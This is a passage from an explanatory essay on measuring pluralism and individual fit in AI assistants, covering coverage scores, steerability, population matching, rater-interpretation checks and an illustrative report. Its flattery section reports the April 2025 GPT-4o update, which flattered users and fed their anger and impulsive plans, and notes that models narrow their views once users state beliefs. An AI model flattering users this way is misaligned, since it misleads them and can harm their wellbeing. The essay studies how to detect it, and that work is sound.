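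Some of the groups were tiny. Each question had about 60 respondents, whom the researchers divided into seven to ten groups on average. The topic of gay conversion had 13 groups. Several models covered two of them, which contained 82% of the respondents, but scored only 0.15 because each of the other eleven groups counted just as much. GPT-4.1 covered a third group, but this raised the share of respondents only to 83.6%, so that group was probably one person. A version of the score that weights groups by size avoids this problem, but models did poorly on it too. Only DeepSeek V3, at 0.53, did better than a hypothetical model that always covers just the largest group.

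The ranking also depended on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on political questions but was significantly below average on questions about everyday life and values, while DeepSeek V3 did the reverse. A Gemini 2.5 Pro judge later scored newer models on the political questions, giving Grok-4 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19. The same judge had scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.10 higher than people did, so the smaller gaps are weak evidence of real differences between the models.

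Training can improve coverage. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) rewarded small models for matching more of a list of reference views without repeating themselves. One model with 3 billion parameters scored 27 before training, when prompted for several views, and 47 after. However, a language model wrote the reference views and people only reviewed them, so the list may leave out views that people hold but language models rarely express.

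### Following a stated view

An assistant that changes its answer when asked hasn't necessarily changed it in the right way. Wu and Bodhwani therefore measure whether the answer moved closer to a target that comes from people:

$$\Delta = D(\text{ordinary response}, \text{target}) - D(\text{steered response}, \text{target})$$

Here $D$ is a distance, and a positive $\Delta$ is an improvement. Suppose Marta asks for slightly less hedging, and the reference response she picks as her ideal has a panel hedging score of 4. The assistant normally scores 5. If it removes every hedge and scores 0, then $\Delta = 1 - 4 = -3$, because it moved in the direction she asked for but ended up further from her ideal.

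For this test, trained assessors score ordinary and steered responses without knowing which is which. If the target is a view instead of an attribute, people who hold that view judge which response represents it more faithfully. The assistant passes if steering brings it closer to the target on at least 80% of prompts, rewording the request makes little difference, and accuracy doesn't fall. The test should include questions on which the groups agree, because an assistant that invents a difference there is relying on a stereotype.

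*STEER-BENCH* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 30 pairs of contrasting Reddit communities, such as parents and people who choose not to have children. Each model saw examples of a community's opinions and then answered multiple-choice questions as that community would. The best models chose the expected answer about 65% of the time, compared with 81% for human experts. GPT-4o wrote the expected answers, so the test partly measures agreement with GPT-4o. The 81% may be mislabelled, since the paper elsewhere gives 0.815 as the experts' chance-corrected agreement with GPT-4o. If so, the experts' accuracy was higher than 81% and the models are further behind them.

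Strong steerability isn't always desirable. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) asked models to support or reject 32 values to different degrees. Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini-2.5 and GLM-4 shifted a lot in both directions, even when told to reject benevolence. Phi-4 and Claude-4 shifted little, especially when told to reject a value. Both would score poorly on a test of steerability alone, although some developers would want a model to resist. The tester must decide beforehand which requests an assistant should follow.

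### Matching a population

For distributional pluralism, the tester draws many responses to the same question, and trained assessors sort them by the view they express. If $P(y)$ is the share of responses that express view $y$ and $Q(y)$ is the share of people who hold it, the total variation distance is

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two have nothing in common. The survey has sampling error, so a model shouldn't be expected to match it perfectly. If 400 people divide 50%, 30% and 20% between three answers, two random halves of that sample typically differ by about 0.05. A model could pass if its distance from the survey is no larger than that and it sometimes gives every answer that at least 5% of people chose. Wu and Bodhwani show why the second condition matters with a model that gives three answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time,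 when people choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chooses.

An overall match can hide large errors about groups. In another of their examples, two groups are the same size, and the first chooses an answer 80% of the time while the second chooses it 20% of the time. The model reverses these figures, giving 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. Its overall figure of 50% is correct, but its distance from each group is 0.6. The tester should therefore apply the pass condition to each group large enough to measure.

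*SimBench* (2025) compared 45 models' predictions with people's answers in 20 datasets. A score of 0 means a model predicts people's answers no better than assuming every answer is equally common, and 100 means a perfect match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

The models in these benchmarks are at least a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to today's assistants. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found four that measured Overton pluralism against people's views. All four measured it for a population as a whole, and none checked whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or group.

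### From disagreement to values

All three tests rely on people's answers, but answers can differ for reasons unrelated to values. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check whether answers are valid measurements before deciding how to combine them. The checks must be done in a particular order.

The tester first repeats some questions to see whether people's answers are stable. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people asked the same political question months apart gave almost random answers. The tester then checks whether people understand the question the same way, and can treat the remaining disagreement as a difference in values only if they do. Looking for differences in values first would produce mistakes, because people who answer at random or understand the question differently from how the tester meant it can seem to hold unusual values.

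A person can take "helpful" to mean comforting every time, so repeated ratings can't reveal that people interpret the word differently. To detect such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend differential item functioning, a method from educational testing. A test question functions differently if equally able people from two groups have different chances of getting it right. For ratings of an assistant, the equivalent of ability is how well the response served the person.

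Suppose 600 people read the same brisk, accurate answer about a deposit. Half mainly use assistants for work, and half mainly for personal support. Everyone says whether the answer was helpful and answers four questions that don't use the word "helpful", such as whether they would want the same answer again. The tester groups people by their level of satisfaction on those four questions, then compares how often the two kinds of user in each group called the answer helpful.

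| Satisfaction on the other questions | Work users who say "helpful" | Support users who say "helpful" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Medium | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| High | 90 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

At level $k$, let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the numbers of work users who say yes and no, $c_k$ and $d_k$ the same for support users, and $n_k$ the total. The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio combines the levels:

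$$\frac{\sum_k a_k d_k / n_k}{\sum_k b_k c_k / n_k} = \frac{9 + 18 + 9}{4 + 8 + 4} = 2.25$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that equally satisfied people in both groups use the word "helpful" the same way. Here, work users have 2.25 times the odds of equally satisfied support users of calling the answer helpful, a difference of about four standard errors. If support users had only liked the answer less, more of them would have been in the low row, but the two groups' percentages within each row would have matched. Part of the difference between the groups therefore comes from how they use the word, and the tester should interview a few people from each group and write a clearer question.

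The tester should also look at each row separately, because a ratio above 1 at one level can cancel a ratio below 1 at another. The method has two weaknesses. It assumes that everyone reads the other four questions alike, and it finds only differences between groups the tester thought to compare. For example, if people who take "helpful" to mean comforting are equally common in both groups, the ratio will be 1 and the tester will miss them.

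Someone advising Marta doesn't need this check, because what she means by "helpful" doesn't matter if she reliably chooses the assistant she wants. A developer who claims that two groups value different things does need it. Different values call for different responses, but if the groups are only reading the question differently, the developer needs a better question.

### Who answers

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues released PRISM in 2024 to show how preferences vary between people. It links each participant's profile to their ratings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a larger dataset that covers more languages.

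| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 473 people in the US and UK | 2,215 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |
| People who judged the same prompt | 1 | At least 10, for 2,582 prompts |

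Unlike PRISM and Arena, Community Alignment has shared prompts, so researchers can separate differences between people from differences between prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also surveyed nationally representative samples from the same five countries, totalling 15,000 people. For everyday prompts, participants chose between a default response and three others the researchers had prepared. One of the three was balanced, and the other two leaned towards opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning. People's choices varied widely within every country. In English, however, all 21 models the researchers tested leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a combination that matched only 41% of people's scores.

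Some of that variation may be noise, because each person's score on a dimension came from about seven choices. If everyone had picked at random from the three prepared responses, their scores would also have varied widely, and at most about a third of people would have fallen in the quarter of the chart where the models were. The survey is good evidence that the models are more alike than people's choices are, but measuring how much people's values differ would require repeated questions.

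The responses people can choose from matter as much as who the people are. A grieving person who wants a response that mentions their faith can't choose one if no model wrote it. When Zhang and colleagues drew four ordinary responses from a model, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking for four responses with diverse values in a single prompt raised this to 60%. They then trained models on simulated preferences for particular values. Models trained on the ordinary responses did little better than chance against the originals, while those trained on the diverse responses won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

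Recruiting from one place can hide these differences. The main Overton benchmark used English speakers in the US, so it can't measure whether a model covers people's views in Brazil. Zhang and colleagues found that some models shifted towards traditional values in Hindi, which an English test would have missed. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) took its range of human views from about 1,200 Reddit threads. A reviewer pointed out that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, and the researchers agreed to present their results as specific to the platform.

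A larger sample doesn't remove the bias from surveying only a platform's members. Suppose members make up 10% of the population, and 70% of them prefer long answers, compared with 40% of everyone else. The share of the whole population that prefers long answers is $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.4 = 43\%$, but the platform's estimate will approach 70% as more members vote. Weighting by age corrects this bias only if members and non-members of the same age have the same preferences.

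### When people like being flattered

The strongest objection to measuring individual fit is that an assistant people like may not be good for them or for others. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users in early trials had liked the update. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released it anyway.

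The expert testers were doing an informal version of descriptive analysis. If OpenAI had defined flattery as an attribute, trained assessors to score it and set a limit beforehand, the testers' unease would have been a measurement that high liking scores could not outweigh. One way to measure flattery is to give the assistant the same weak letter twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. Assessors then score how much each reply praises the letter, without knowing who supposedly wrote it, and any extra praise for the user's version is flattery.

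Flattery also makes models less pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues found that models covered a narrower range of views once a user had revealed their own belief. An assistant could therefore pass an Overton test with neutral prompts but fail it when users state their beliefs, so the tester should run both versions.

### Who sets the common standards

A natural reply to the objection is that the tester should treat effects on other people like accuracy and safety, and check them against common standards separately from individual fit. Marta might enjoy a letter that accuses her landlord of fraud without evidence, but the letter would harm the landlord, who has no say in the evaluation.

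But somebody has to choose those standards. Sorensen and colleagues define a correct answer as one that evidence can establish or that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds accept. A reasonable answer needs only suggestive evidence or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". Someone must decide how large those groups have to be and which views an assistant should refuse to adopt. A company could present its own opinions as common standards and measure pluralism only on the remaining questions.

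This is a serious worry, but relying on liking alone doesn't avoid it. Anyone who builds a leaderboard that counts only votes has also chosen a standard, namely that the voters' approval is enough. It is better for the tester to publish each standard and who chose it, and to show how the results would change under a stricter or looser limit. People outside the company can then challenge a particular limit.

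OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, similarly combines common standards with individual fit. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, described balancing user autonomy with precautions against harm. The October 2026 version, introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation. Models should serve what people value, but within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and under human oversight.

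In the new version, a person's instructions are ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value. This gives some protection against flattery. If Marta tells an assistant to criticise her drafts bluntly but keeps giving a thumbs-up to praise, her instruction should normally count for more. A tester could measure how often users' choices go against their standing instructions, and treat those choices with caution.

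The Spec leaves open who should draw the boundaries. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the company wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Publishing the boundaries helps people understand them, but OpenAI still sets them.

### A report on one assistant

A report on one assistant could list each result with its own margin of error, because a single score would hide most of what these tests measure. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that the report also state which form of pluralism the developer claims, whom the tester asked and how they were recruited, where the responses came from, and how many people were in each group.

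The figures below are invented. Twelve trained assessors scored 100 responses, and 300 users each made 40 blind choices between the assistant and a rival.

| Measurement | Result | Reliability or 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| **Attribute profile** | | |
| Hedging, from 0 to 10 | 6.8 | Reliability 0.91 |
| Warmth, from 0 to 10 | 4.1 | Reliability 0.84 |
| Extra praise for the user's own work | 1.9 points | Reliability 0.55 |
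| **Common standards** | | |
| Factual answers without a serious error | 94% of 500 | 92% to 96% |
| Dangerous requests it helped with | 1.2% of 1,000 | 0.6% to 2.1% |
| Letters with unsupported accusations | 4% of 200 | 2% to 8% |
| **Pluralism** | | |
| Coverage of views on 40 questions | 0.55 | 0.47 to 0.63 |
| Requests where steering moved it closer to the target | 85% of 120 | 79% to 91% |
| **Individual fit** | | |
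| Average user's win rate for the assistant | 58% | 56% to 60% |
| Range for the middle 80% of users | 43% to 73% | Reliability of one user's rate 0.72 |
| Worst-served segment: 45 users who prefer short answers | 44% | 40% to 48% |

The range of individual fit excludes variation caused by noise in people's choices. The users' observed win rates have a variance of 0.0201, but with 40 choices each, chance alone would produce a variance of about 0.0057. The remaining 0.0144 comes from real differences between users, so the reliability is $0.0144/0.0201 = 0.72$. The standard deviation of these real differences is 0.12, which means about 25% of users would be better served by the rival. Counting the users who chose the rival more often would give about 29%.

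The tester used half of each person's choices to form the segments and the other half to measure win rates. Using the same choices for both would make the worst-served segment look worse than it is, because some of its members would be placed in it by chance.

If the developer had set a 1% limit on helping with dangerous requests, this assistant would have failed, and its 58% win rate could not make up for that. The extra praise is a warning sign, but the measure is too unreliable to rank this assistant against others for flattery. The 44% win rate among 45 users is easier to act on. The assistant usually follows steering requests, so the tester could tell it to write short answers for those users and repeat the comparison. If the win rate then rises above 50%, the developer needs to change a default setting for them rather than build a different assistant.
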